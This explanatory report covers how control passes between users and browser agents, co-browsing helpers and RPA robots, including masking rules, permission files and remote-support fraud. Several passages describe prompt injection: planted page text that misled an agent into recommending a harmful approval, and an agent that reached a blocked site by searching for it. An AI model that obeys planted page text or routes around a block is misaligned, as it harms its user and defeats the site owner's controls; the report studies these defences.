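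When ChatGPT agent reached a login, it paused, and the user opened a menu, took full control of the remote browser, signed in and returned control. During 2026 OpenAI began replacing this with narrower requests. With the cloud browser's sign-in form, the user fills in a few boxes without having to operate the browser. Before the form appears, OpenAI has a second model check the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the live website.

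On 2 December 2026 OpenAI also stopped requiring users to type their logins for "dots", its name for ChatGPT assistants that keep working between chats. A dot can now sign in to supported websites with a saved login once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Payments had changed in a similar way a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes a wallet that lets the user review the merchant, items and total, then authorize the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent receives a substitute for the card number. OpenAI still requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

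Replacing a takeover with an approval avoids most of the handback problem, because the user changes nothing else on the page and the agent has little to catch up on. But the user also sees less. Someone who takes over a browser to sign in sees the whole page and might notice that the agent has opened the wrong claim, whereas a request to approve a login shows only the login. And because the dot stays signed in until the session expires, its next task on that site may not stop for a login.

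Anthropic's Claude uses another method, handing control to a password manager for logins. If the user approves a login, 1Password fills it in, and Claude stops reading the page until 1Password signals that it has finished, so nobody has to press Done. By the time Claude resumes reading, the browser has submitted the password, which is no longer visible. Claude learns which login was used, but Anthropic states that Claude can't see the password, the one-time code or the rest of the vault.

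While Claude controls the browser, the user can't sign in to other websites with the 1Password extension, but can still open it to cancel Claude's task. This is one of the few cases of floor control in which the person loses the floor to the agent. The restriction probably protects the vault, since an agent controlling the browser might otherwise use a sign-in suggestion meant for the user.

### When people step in and whether they give control back

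*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, early 2026) gives some evidence of how users actually behave, which product pages do not. Its dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 tasks from 20 people. Each participant did ten set tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under 2,000 dollars, and ten of their own choice. They used CowPilot, a Chrome extension that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. CowPilot highlighted each action it proposed, and the participant could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

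People took about one step in six, judging by the paper's averages per task, which imply about 2,640 agent steps and 500 human steps. The totals given in the text are 2,748 and 1,476. The averages are more believable because they fit the paper's figure of 16 to 22 percent for human involvement, and the totals do not.

Guo and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, for how many steps, how late in the task, and whether the agent acted again afterwards. They call the last of these the handback rate. If user *u* intervened $M_u$ times across all tasks, the rate is

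$$\text{handback}(u) = \frac{1}{M_u}\sum_{e} b_e$$

where $b_e$ is 1 if the agent took at least one more action after intervention *e*, and 0 if it took none. Suppose an employee corrects the currency on an expense claim, lets the agent continue, and then presses Submit personally as the last step. The employee has intervened twice and returned control once, so the rate is one half.

The employee in that example may have been satisfied with the agent and wanted only to press the final button personally. A low handback rate can therefore mean either that the user gave up on the agent or that the user kept the final step, which is a sensible way to supervise. The formula also counts a handback as complete if the agent does anything afterwards, including undoing the user's correction.

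The researchers then used a clustering method to sort the 20 participants into four groups.

| Style | How often they intervene | When they intervene | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late in the task | They tend to keep control and finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | They return control some of the time |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | The agent does most tasks from start to finish |
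| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They consistently return control |

These descriptions are useful, but they are not established types of people. The researchers set the number of groups at four, with an average of five people in each. All the participants were between 20 and 30 and had some familiarity with agents. Well over half the tasks they chose themselves were searches for information, where a mistake does little harm. Someone who is hands-off when an agent looks up the price of a car might behave quite differently when it works on a tax return.

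Participants gave several reasons for intervening. Sometimes the agent made an error, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished a product search or repeating an action that did nothing. At other times it did something reasonable that the user did not want. For example, people who asked for toothpaste often had not named a brand and realized they cared about it only when they saw the agent's choice. Participants also took over to handle menus and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Some stopped the agent before it had made any mistake, especially when a mistake would be permanent or they had already had to repeat the task.

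The toothpaste case is a problem for any scheme that relies on instructions given in advance. The user couldn't have written a "you" step for the brand, because they didn't know the brand mattered until they watched the agent.

### Agents that predict an intervention

If an agent could tell when its user was about to step in, it could stop and ask at those points and leave the user alone otherwise. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene, based on the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action. They left out the hands-off group, who had supplied no interventions to learn from.

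The best model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, correctly predicted whether the user would intervene at 85.3 percent of the test steps. Always predicting "no intervention" gives the same score, because users let the agent continue at 85.3 percent of those steps. The published rates imply 37 interventions in 251 steps. The model predicted an intervention at 16 steps, was right at 8 of them, and missed the other 29 interventions.

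The paper's headline result is that the trained models improved by 61.4 to 63.4 percent over the same models before training. Untrained Gemma asked the user to step in at nearly nine steps in ten, so it was wrong most of the time. Much of the improvement came from training it to ask less often.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model not trained to predict interventions, predicted 16 of the 37, twice as many as the trained Gemma, but it also raised 59 false alarms. Which model is better depends on the task. Fifty-nine needless questions would ruin a flight search but might be tolerable in a batch of payments. Both models are now old, and a current one may well predict better.

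Guo and colleagues also report a timing score, which deducts points for early false alarms. The trained Gemma scores 0.303, barely above an untrained Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.293. Little can be concluded from that difference, because a model that never asks would score about 0.68 under the printed formula, but the paper reports its score as 0.

A better model would still learn from when people intervened, which can differ from when they should have. If a participant overlooked a wrong date and let the agent continue, the training data would mark that step as needing no intervention. A model that copied its users perfectly would also copy their lapses, so it would not alert them when they were most likely to miss something.

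In a follow-up, the researchers put their predictor into the agent, so that it asked for the user only when it predicted an intervention. Four of the original participants returned and twelve new people joined. Their average ratings were 36.8 percent higher than those the original group had given the earlier version. The rating for whether the agent had made the task faster rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The twelve newcomers had never used the earlier version, and four returning participants are too few to show whether the two groups rate alike. People evidently preferred fewer interruptions, but the ratings don't measure whether they caught as many of the agent's mistakes.

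## What a co-browsing helper can see and press

A co-browsing helper who has control of a customer's page can usually use only part of it. The website's owner can hide a field or disable a button for the helper alone, so the customer can still use both. How precisely the owner can set these limits depends on how the tool shares the page.

### Copying the page or streaming a picture of it

A browser turns the code of a web page into a tree of objects called the Document Object Model (DOM). An expense claim form, for example, would be one object containing a field for the amount, a list of categories and a Submit button, each with attributes such as a name or a type. VSight's *What is Co-Browsing?* describes two common ways to share a page. The software can send the DOM to the helper's browser, which rebuilds the page from it, or stream a rendered image of the page.

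With DOM copying, the software receives the amount and the Submit button as separate objects, so a rule can pick out either one with a selector similar to those software robots use to find buttons. A streamed image of the same page contains only pixels, so the software would have to work out where the card number appears and follow it as the page scrolls. The redaction that Amazon Web Services offers for recordings of support workers' screens can mask whole windows but not individual fields.

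LogMeIn Rescue's *What is Co-Browsing & How Does it Work?* describes opening the page in a separate cloud browser and streaming it to both people. LogMeIn sells this method and advises against DOM copying, which has to re-create the website on the helper's side. Zoom's *Limitations and support* warns that the copy may be missing images and fonts, and the site's owner has to add Zoom's code to every page the two people will visit together.

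A cloud browser could in principle black out a field before producing the image, because it still has the DOM at that point. Rules for single elements become impractical only when the software has nothing but the image.

### Masking a card number

Suppose the expenses form asks for the number of the card used to pay for the hotel, and the site's owner has set a rule to mask that field. When the employee, who is co-browsing with the finance helpdesk, types the first digit, the co-browsing code in the employee's browser finds that the field matches the rule and shows the helper an asterisk instead. According to *DOM Restrictions*, the documentation for Genesys Co-browse, neither Genesys' server nor the helper's browser ever receives the masked data. The expenses site still gets the card number when the employee submits the form.

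When the employee clicks into the masked field, Genesys also displays a notice that the helper can't see what the employee types there. If the helper tries to change the field, Genesys tells them that only the customer can use it, so they won't mistake the masking for a fault.

Masking a password can still reveal its length. In 2017, *No boundaries*, by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, examined session-replay scripts, which record visits to a website so that its owner can play them back later. These scripts use masking rules similar to those in co-browsing. Two session-replay services replaced each character of a password with a masking character.

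Vendors differ on what they mask by default. Talkative's tool never transfers password fields, according to *Redacting Data from Agent*. With Cobrowse.io, the helper can see passwords and card numbers until the website owner lists them, according to *Redact sensitive data*. Zoom also shows everything by default. A customer who has seen data masked on one company's website can't assume that another company has set up masking.

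### Blocking the Submit button

A blocked control is a button or field that the helper can see but cannot operate. Genesys Co-browse comes with one such rule already in place. Here it is in plain form, followed by a masking rule that the owner of the expenses site might add:

```
on pages:  all
block:     [type=submit]

on pages:  any address containing "new-claim"
mask:      [name=card-number]
```

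The first rule blocks any element with the attribute `type="submit"` on every page that carries the co-browsing code. The helper can correct the date, type the amount and choose the hotel category, but only the employee can press Submit. A CoScripter script can divide the work in the same way, but its users can edit the script, whereas a Genesys helper cannot change the rule during a session.

Zoom recommends the same arrangement in *Add features*: the helper fills in fields, and the customer reviews and submits the form. However, once the owner has switched on remote editing, Zoom blocks no elements by default. Zoom states that the helper cannot submit forms, but also tells owners to list every submit control to prevent this, so it is safer to assume that the owner has to list them. Zoom describes its sample code as blocking submit buttons, among other things, but the sample lists only a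 payment section and read-only fields. A developer who copied it could leave the Submit button open to the helper.

ScreenMeet's *Remote Control* (2022) describes a label that the page's owner can add to its code to prevent the helper from operating a button, such as "Confirm Order", or a whole form. The label stays with the button if a developer moves it to another page, so there is no separate list to update.

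Other tools set permissions more coarsely. 8x8's *Co-browsing* describes three modes, each applying to the whole session. In full control, the default, the helper can navigate and fill in forms. Partial control allows navigation but disables forms, and the third mode only lets the helper watch and highlight things. No mode lets the helper fill in a form while reserving the Submit button for the customer.

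### Where the rules break

These three buttons could look identical on the expenses form:

```
<input type="submit" value="Submit">
<button>Submit</button>
<button type="button" onclick="sendClaim()">Submit</button>
```

The selector `[type=submit]` matches only the first. The second has no type in its code, although browsers treat a button inside a form as a submit button by default. The third runs a script that sends the claim. With the default rule alone, a helper could probably press the second or third. Genesys lets owners add rules for ordinary buttons and for links to pages such as a checkout, but someone first has to notice that those buttons and links matter. Zoom warns that some fields submit a form as soon as the helper edits them or presses Enter, so the owner may have to block fields as well as buttons.

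The rule also blocks too much. The button next to a search box is often a submit button, so the helper would have to ask the customer to press Search. Owners can write exceptions, but these are easy to get wrong. In Genesys's sample configuration, one rule is meant to unblock a particular submit button on certain pages, but another blocks every submit button on every page, and Genesys states that the rules are cumulative. The exception therefore appears to do nothing, which is a safer mistake than unblocking too much.

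A tool can't control some elements, whatever the owner writes. Even in the partial-control mode that is supposed to disable forms, 8x8 can't stop helpers from operating form elements that aren't native to the browser, such as a website's custom drop-down lists. On the expense claim, a helper in that mode might still be able to change the category from hotel to meals.

Zoom's masking doesn't cover elements inside the Shadow DOM, a section of a page that a component keeps separate from the main tree. This may do little harm at present, because Zoom also lists the Shadow DOM as content it can't copy to the helper. The gap would matter if Zoom started copying this content before it could mask it.

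Rules also go out of date. Englehardt and colleagues found session-replay services on 482 of the 50,000 most visited websites and tested six on their own test pages. One service, FullStory, masked card fields with the standard label `cc-number` but collected the number from any form without it. On the account page of the clothing store Bonobos, FullStory received the full card number as the customer typed.

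The pharmacy section of Walgreens leaked patient data despite extensive masking and strong legal reasons to get it right. On the page for requesting a prescription, Walgreens had hidden the patient's name, the doctor's name and the quantity, but not the drug. The patient's name had leaked from an earlier page, so anyone with the recording could connect a named person to an antidepressant. Englehardt and colleagues warn that someone has to review the masking rules even when a site only changes an element's class name or loads the data into a different type of element. Their study is old and concerned recordings, but live co-browsing tools still depend on selectors written in advance.

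### Listing what to hide or what to show

Most of these leaks come from hide lists, which name what the helper must not see and leave everything else visible. A show list names what the helper may see and hides the rest. Cobrowse.io offers both and calls the show list "Private by Default".

Suppose the finance department adds a field for the employee's bank account number and nobody updates the rules. With a hide list, the helper sees the number. The form works normally, so the mistake could go unnoticed for years. With a show list, the helper sees a blank space and will probably complain during the next call. Both updates are equally easy to forget, but the helper's complaint gets the show list fixed.

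Cobrowse.io argues in *Private by Default* that a company that lists the fields to hide has to check every sensitive field before each release of its website. The vendor is promoting its own feature, but Englehardt and colleagues recommend much the same approach: services should mask everything a visitor types and let website owners list the fields known to be safe. They also found that text a website displays, such as a home address on an account page, had less protection than typed text. None of the services masked displayed text automatically, and all of it leaked in their tests.

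A show list takes more work to set up, and a helper who sees mostly blank spaces can't help much. An owner in a hurry might list the whole form as visible, which could expose the new bank field.

The same choice exists for buttons. Genesys's default blocks one type of button and permits the rest, so it doesn't block the Submit button that runs a script. Letting the helper press only listed controls would block that button, because nobody would have listed it.

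### What browser agents can see and press

Fields could be masked from an agent that receives a page as text, just as they are from a co-browsing helper. An agent that receives screenshots is more like a helper watching a streamed image. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that anything visible there becomes part of the conversation, so Claude receives the card number if it is on the screen. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts, so the user has to keep whole websites from Claude by hand, whereas masking hides single fields.

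Saved passwords are the main exception. Anthropic's arrangement with 1Password keeps them from Claude. Parker (2025) states in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google's Gemini has no direct access to passwords stored in Google Password Manager.

Restrictions on whole websites are much better developed, and software outside the model enforces many of them. A company can give Anthropic lists of the websites Claude may use and the websites it must never use. In Anthropic's built-in browser, an employee can still open a blocked page by typing its address, but Claude's tools don't work there. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists similar policies for auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome.

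Google has also designed a restriction that resembles masking. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of origins, roughly website addresses, from which Gemini may read, and another set on which it may also click and type. If an advertisement inside a page comes from an origin outside both sets, Chrome doesn't send it to the model, so its text can't mislead the agent. But the amount and the card number on an expense claim come from the same origin, so Gemini gets both or neither. A separate model, which never reads untrusted web pages, judges which origins are relevant to the task. Parker notes that the first version tracked only the set for reading and writing.

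Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can restrict data by type. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) explains that the product's data-loss rules can block attempts to send personal or financial data to public AI models. Such a rule might catch a card number in a field that nobody had listed, if the software recognised it as a card number.

Control over single actions depends far more on models. In Chrome, a second Gemini model checks a description of each action the agent proposes and can veto any it judges not to serve the user's goal. This model doesn't receive the page, so planted text can't reach it directly. Google promises only that the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message, but the confirmation before banking and medical sites relies on a fixed list.

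Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, whatever the user has permitted. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* doesn't specify what enforces this. In the mode that skips approvals, which has no automatic checks, the ban probably depends on Claude following it. Anthropic's documentation also lists entering sensitive data as prohibited in one place and as allowed with the user's explicit permission in another. Software can test whether a button matches a selector, but a person or model has to decide what data counts as sensitive.

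Some Google engineers want the browser to restrict an agent's clicks and typing. They have proposed an extension to WebDriver BiDi, a protocol for automating browsers, according to IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026), a Chinese news report from November. The agent would have to request each permission, and the user or the browser could refuse or later revoke it. For example, a user could let an agent look for products in an online shop but block it from an outside payment site. The permissions don't distinguish between buttons by function, so an agent allowed to click on a site could still press Delete. The proposal is a prototype, and Google hasn't decided whether to put it in Chrome.

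### Websites without rules for agents

Genesys can block a particular button because the website's owner installed the tool and wrote a rule for that button. Browser agents visit many websites whose owners have written no rules for them. This is the main reason to doubt that blocking controls will work for browser agents.

Genesys's default is a partial answer, since `[type=submit]` requires no knowledge of the website. A browser could apply the same rule to agents everywhere, so that the agent filled in each form and the user submitted it. This would suit the expense claim, which has one form and one important button, but it would frustrate the user of an agent comparing flights on ten websites, who would have to press Search on most of them. The rule would also fail to block any button that Genesys's default doesn't catch.

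Another reply is to ask owners for rules. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose that each website publish a file called `agent-permissions.json`. A rule for the expenses site could look like this:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#submit-claim",
  "allowed": false
}
```

The software that drives the agent's browser checks the file before each click and blocks any click the file forbids, even if the model has been misled. A rule can also require a person's approval or set a limit, such as ten posts an hour. These are essentially Genesys's rules in a public file, so they too can miss a button or break after a redesign.

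Compliance is voluntary. Marro and colleagues point to `robots.txt`, a file listing the parts of a website that automated visitors should leave alone. Major search engines have consistently followed it, but programs that collect web data in bulk often ignore it. Agent developers have some reason to comply, since websites could then block only the agents that don't. The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, which a hostile website could use to mislead an agent, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat it as untrusted.

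Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, argue that clicks are the wrong thing to restrict. When they stopped an agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Their system, CELLMATE, checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server. If all three Submit buttons on the expenses form send the same request, one rule covers them all:

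```
POST  expenses.example/claims/*/submit   =  SubmitClaim
SubmitClaim                              :  deny
```

The first line is from an "agent sitemap", a list of the website's requests and what each one does. The second is a rule that uses the list. Rules can also have conditions, such as allowing a purchase only if the total is under 50 dollars. An agent could get around that limit by placing two orders of 49 dollars, so CELLMATE can also count orders.

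CELLMATE blocked the attacks in WASP, a set of tests that use web pages designed to mislead agents, and added between 7.25 and 15 percent to the time taken. But the researchers had to write the 51-entry sitemap for GitLab, a website for software projects, by hand. If a website's sitemap is incomplete, the agent keeps whatever access it had before. CELLMATE therefore fixes the problem of disguised buttons, but somebody still has to describe each website. Meng and colleagues suggest that outsiders could do this, as the maintainers of EasyList do for ad blockers. That seems plausible for large websites, and the addresses of requests probably change less often than page layouts, but small websites might wait a long time for a volunteer.

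Websites may also describe their actions for commercial reasons. WebMCP is a proposed way for a page to offer agents named actions in place of buttons. An expenses site could offer "save draft" and leave out "submit claim", which would be a show list for actions. In August, Southern (*WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products. In September, Nabors (*WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, 2026) noted that it was still a draft and not on track to become an official web standard, and that Microsoft, which co-wrote it, had left it off by default in Edge.

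Leaving "submit claim" off the list wouldn't stop an agent that can still click the ordinary Submit button. An employer could prevent this, because it runs the expenses site and can require a browser that blocks the request. A traveller whose agent books a hotel on someone else's website would instead have to rely on the browser's general restrictions and the model's judgment.

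## Consent to remote control, and how fraud defeats it

A website owner's rules on masking and blocked controls matter only once the customer has let a helper into the session. Co-browsing and remote-support tools split that permission into several steps, so a customer can agree to one and refuse the next.

### From session code to full control

Suppose an employee who is stuck on the hotel claim phones the finance helpdesk, and both people open Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-support program for Windows. As Microsoft's *Use Quick Assist to help users* explains, the helper signs in, gets a session code and reads it out over the phone. The employee types in the code, and a dialog asks for permission to share the screen. If the employee clicks Allow, the helper can see the screen but can't control the computer. The helper has to request control separately, and the employee can allow or deny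 it in a second dialog. The code expires after ten minutes, according to Computer Hope's *Quick Assist*.

The code connects the right two computers, but it is poor evidence of who the helper is. Anyone with a Microsoft account can generate one, and the employee sees only the helper's first name and last initial. In the phone procedure in Google Cloud's *Use Screen Share*, the customer instead gets a six-digit code from the company's website and reads it to the support worker. An impostor would presumably need access to the company's support software to use that code, so this procedure offers more protection, provided the customer is on the real website.

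Google Cloud starts every session in a view-only mode. The support worker can request control only while a screen share is active, and the customer receives a message describing the access requested. Another mode lets the support worker follow the customer from one browser tab to the next, but turning it on disables remote control.

Oracle's *Cobrowse with a Customer* describes finer levels:

| Oracle's level | What the helper can do |
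|---|---|
| View Only | See the customer's active window |
| View + Pointer | Also point at things with a separate, labelled pointer |
| View + True Pointer | Also move the customer's own pointer, without clicking |
| Full Control | Click, type and open other pages |

The pointer levels would suit the expense claim, because the helper could point at "Hotel" in the category list and leave the click to the employee. For full control, the customer has to answer a separate consent message. In Oracle's advanced mode, which needs its own invitation, full control extends to the customer's desktop and other companies' websites, so two customers who agreed to "full control" may have agreed to very different things.

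Some tools also show when control is on. In Glance's *Remote Assist*, when the visitor clicks Yes to the helper's request for control, a green dot appears on the helper's control icon and the screen border turns red. Glance doesn't specify whose screen border, although the visitor needs the warning most. The border doesn't show whether the helper is using control properly. Glance limits control to the website where the owner installed the tool.

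Either side can normally end the session. With Glance's restricted-editing option, the visitor takes back control by moving the mouse. Microsoft's *Solve PC problems remotely using Quick Assist* explains that "Cancel control" ends the helper's control but lets them keep watching, while "Leave" ends the session. Oracle lets the customer disconnect at any time and notifies both people.

All of these steps let the customer refuse, but an ordinary support call gives them little reason to. *How to Let Our Support Team Access Your Windows 10 or 11*, a guide from the Australian company Domain Central, tells customers to click Allow when asked, to choose full control in most cases, and to stay at the computer in case the technician needs them to confirm something or Windows asks for permission. These instructions are reasonable, but they have the customer answer prompts rather than check the technician's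 work, and a dishonest helper would give the same ones.

### Losses to fake support

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 47,794 complaints in 2025 about people posing as technical or customer support. Reported losses were $2.13 billion, up from $1.46 billion in 2024 and $0.92 billion in 2023. Only investment fraud and business email fraud cost more. The average loss per complaint rose from about $24,600 in 2023 to about $44,700 in 2025.

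People aged 60 or over lost $1.04 billion, nearly half the total, but their losses rose by only 6 percent in 2025. Losses among everyone else, including people who gave no age, more than doubled. A few very large cases could explain some of that increase, but it is still a reason not to treat this fraud as a problem only for older people.

These figures cover all fake support, including cases where nobody took control of a computer, and they leave out victims who didn't complain to the FBI. WSOC TV's *‘Very depressed’* (2026) reported a case in October in which a woman said she lost $22,500 after people posing as Microsoft persuaded her to give them remote access to her computer, where they obtained her banking information.

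Companies are targets too. In 2024, Microsoft reported that a criminal group it calls Storm-1811, known for using ransomware, was misusing Quick Assist, and later that the group was posing as IT staff on the chat service Teams. *Impersonating IT support* (Patil, Sangwa and colleagues, 2026) described another campaign in September that used Teams and a false IT identity to gain remote access.

Employees let the attackers in through Quick Assist, so the attackers didn't need a flaw in the software. In a separate account of such attacks, Microsoft writes that attackers persuade users to override "multiple, clearly presented security warnings", and that granting remote access often takes less than a minute. A permission ceiling like UiPath's wouldn't have stopped them either. Apart from some Windows permission prompts, a Quick Assist helper has the same permissions as the user, and an account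 holder's own permissions are enough to empty the account.

### Why watching didn't protect the victims

The best evidence of what happens during these sessions is about ten years old. Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2016), in *Dial One for Scam*, phoned 60 scammers while posing as people who knew little about computers. They gave each scammer access to a virtual machine, a simulated computer they could reset afterwards, and recorded the session. They took care to keep the machines free of malicious software.

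The scammers opened ordinary Windows tools and presented normal output as signs of an infection. In 67 percent of the calls, they pointed to background services that weren't running, which is normal on any Windows computer. The list of services was genuine and the caller could see all of it, but the scammers' explanation of it was false.

A person can catch a lie or a mistake only if they can see the screen and know what it should show. An employee working beside a familiar robot usually knows. The people these scammers target can also see the screen, but they depend on the scammer to explain it. In 40 percent of the calls, the screen itself was misleading because the scammer had used the remote access to display a false warning that seemed to come from the computer.

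The scammers waited an average of 17 minutes before mentioning a price. In five transcribed calls, they spoke 1,367 words on average and the callers 530. Miramirkhani and colleagues suspect that a longer explanation makes people more willing to pay, though they didn't test this. In the last ten calls, the researchers told the scammers they didn't believe them. Six of the ten scammers stayed polite and offered more evidence, such as a company website. A victim who voiced a doubt would often have heard another explanation from the same person.

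The researchers followed every instruction and acted shocked when they were supposed to, so their own script partly determined how much each side spoke. They never paid, and the study can't show how many real callers believed the story. The fraud has probably changed since then. Scammers asked for an average of 291 dollars in the study, far less than the losses people now report to the FBI, although an asking price and a total loss are different measures.

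### Warnings, blocks and limits on control

Microsoft advises people to accept help only if they contacted Microsoft or their own IT staff directly. Direct contact matters because the scams in the 2016 study relied on victims calling a number on a web page themselves. *By Hook or by Crook* (2017) reports an eight-month search for such pages, which found more than 9,000 related web domains and 3,365 phone numbers. Many of the pages looked professional and appeared in ordinary search results as well as advertisements, so someone who looks up a support number and calls it may still reach a scammer.

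Quick Assist now displays a fraud warning, and users must tick a box before granting access. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) describes this as useful friction for people who are distracted, but gives no figure for how many people stop at the warning. The older calls give reason to doubt that it works well, since a victim reads the warning while talking to someone ready to explain it away. When the remote-support program TeamViewer displayed a prominent warning, some scammers worked it into their story, and others used old versions of such programs that had no warning.

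Automatic blocking doesn't depend on the victim's judgment. Microsoft ends a Quick Assist session if it detects signs of a scam, and blocks connections with suspicious attributes, such as a link to a known malicious actor. In 2025 it reported blocking an average of 4,415 connection attempts a day, or 5.46 percent of the total, which implies about 81,000 attempts a day. But Microsoft doesn't report how many of the blocked connections were fraudulent, or how many frauds were among the 76,000 or so that went through.

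Other changes limit what a remote helper can do. Microsoft's *New behavior restricting certain applications to autofill credentials* (2026) warns that, since the January updates, Windows sign-in dialogs may ignore typing from remote-support or screen-sharing tools. When they do, the person at the computer has to enter the password. Microsoft made the change to close a security hole, but it may also break some automated logins. A helper will find it harder to enter a stolen password but can still persuade the user to type one.

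An attacker can also send a file that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and shares local resources with it. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop adds new safeguards for connections opened from RDP files* (2026) describes a dialog, introduced in April, that appears before such a connection. The dialog shows the remote computer's address and, where available, the file's publisher, and it keeps all requested access off until the user turns it on. Someone who clicks through without reading therefore shares none of the requested resources, whereas clicking Allow in Quick Assist shares the whole screen.

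Employers can take the decision to accept remote control away from employees. Microsoft recommends that companies that don't use Quick Assist uninstall or block it. It also offers Remote Help, which works only within one organisation and lets administrators choose who may act as a helper. The two products share a network address, so blocking that address to stop Quick Assist also disrupts Remote Help. Microsoft also suggests that a helpdesk and its employees agree on a spoken phrase that an outsider wouldn't know. The phrase gives the employee a reason to believe that the helper works for the company, which the session code can't do.

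Banks can freeze a fraudulent transfer after the victim has paid, and an FBI team asks them to do so. In one case from August 2025, home buyers had sent over $449,000 to a criminal's account, and the bank still had all of it. But those buyers had been deceived by false payment instructions sent by email, not by fake support. More than half of the 2025 losses to fake support came from complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency, and a bank can't freeze money that has already left the banking system.

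Microsoft and the FBI have published no figures showing that any of these measures reduced losses to fake support. The strongest argument for automatic blocks, safe defaults and employers' bans is that they don't depend on the victim recognizing the scam. The recorded calls and Microsoft's investigations suggest that victims often fail to recognize it even when warned.

### When the helper is a browser agent

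Separate consent to view and to control should carry over easily to browser agents. The Chat and Work modes of the ChatGPT extension for Chrome already come close to this separation. Oracle's pointer levels would be worth copying too. An agent could outline the right category on the expense form and leave the click to the employee, as Claxton and Blackwell's extension can. A clear sign that control is on may be more useful with an agent than with a human helper, because no voice on the phone reminds the user that the agent is working on the page.

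Many victims of support fraud could see the screen and could have ended the session at any moment. When Microsoft announced User Transparency and Consent, a Windows security initiative, Ari Weinstein of OpenAI told the company that people need "visibility and control" as agents become more capable. People do need both, but these victims had them and were still defrauded.

Measures that identify the helper work poorly for browser agents. The user starts the agent, and it is the genuine product, so a session code, a secret phrase or a check on the helper's account would find nothing wrong. The danger is usually that a web page misleads the agent and the user then relies on the agent's description of the page, not that the agent is trying to deceive anyone.

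In Hossen's experiment, the planted note about a blocked export worked much like a scammer's claim that a normal computer is infected. The agent treated the note as true and, when the service rejected the approval, usually recommended the approval to the user. The user would have had good reason to trust the agent.

This could be harder to resist than a phone scam, because the agent applies no pressure and may have been right many times before. Asking why the approval is necessary may not help, since the agent's answer would probably come from the same page. But the agent gains nothing from the fraud and might change its answer if the user raised a specific doubt, whereas most of the scammers the researchers challenged kept up their story.

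The user needs some information that the page and the agent can't reword. The new Remote Desktop dialog is a useful model because it displays the other computer's address, even if the person on the phone calls it something else. A browser could similarly display an outside application's name and the permissions it would receive next to the user's original request, before the agent grants access. Someone who had asked only for a summary of a page could then see that the permissions don't match the request, without knowing anything about billing exports. The display would help less if the user had asked the agent to "complete any pending setup tasks", because almost any approval could look like part of that job.

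## When the work stops and a person must decide

People give consent before a helper starts work. A software robot can also stop partway through a job, either because something went wrong or because its developer put a checkpoint there. RPA vendors have had to work out who responds and how the job resumes.

Suppose a finance department has an unattended robot that copies approved hotel claims into the accounting system. The claims wait in a UiPath queue, and the robot processes them one at a time. Two of them fail. The accounting system freezes during the first, so the robot can't find the amount field. The second has no cost centre, which the system requires.

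### Technical and business exceptions

The frozen screen causes a technical exception, which UiPath calls an application exception. The missing cost centre causes a business exception, because data the robot depends on is incomplete or missing. UiPath's example is a phone number with a missing digit. A frozen application may recover, so UiPath retries the claim automatically if the company switched on retries when it created the queue. Retrying can't supply a cost centre, so by default UiPath doesn't retry business exceptions and suggests notifying a person instead.

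A developer has to write a test that tells the robot which type to report, such as "if the cost centre is empty, fail with a business exception", and may choose the wrong type or forget a case. Some failures also don't fit the types neatly. If the web team has renamed the Submit button "Send", the robot reports a technical exception because it can't find the button, but retrying won't help until a developer changes the selector.

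Retries can also do harm. If the accounting system froze just after accepting the first claim, a second attempt could pay for the same hotel twice, so the script should check for an existing entry before creating one.

### From the queue to a reviewer

A claim can take several routes through UiPath's queue:

```
New -> In Progress -> Successful
                   -> Failed, technical -> retry as a new item
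                   -> Failed, business  -> reviewer
                   -> Abandoned         -> reviewer
```

A technical failure can also go to a reviewer, for example when retries haven't helped. UiPath marks a claim as abandoned if it has been in progress for about 24 hours. This should catch a claim that was open when the robot's computer lost power, although a day is a long wait for an urgent payment.

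Someone has to assign a reviewer, who then sees the claim on a page of review requests and can mark it "In Review", "Verified" or "Retried". Marking it "Retried" creates a new item in the queue, which helps only if somebody has fixed the cause of the failure. "Verified" rules out a retry and changes a column on the queue page, but does nothing else. Unless somebody also enters the claim by hand, it can be both failed and verified while the employee is still waiting for the money.

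UiPath doesn't let anyone change the reviewer once the claim has a review status. If the reviewer marks the missing cost centre as "In Review" and goes on holiday, the claim could wait until they return. But the claim is at least listed with a reason, and the robot can continue with the rest of the queue.

### Approval tasks

A developer can also make the robot stop even when nothing has gone wrong. For a claim above 200 euros, the script might create a form showing the bill and the amount, with buttons to approve or reject the claim. UiPath's *Wait For Form Task And Resume* describes the next step, which suspends the script until a person completes the form. The script can then act on the answer.

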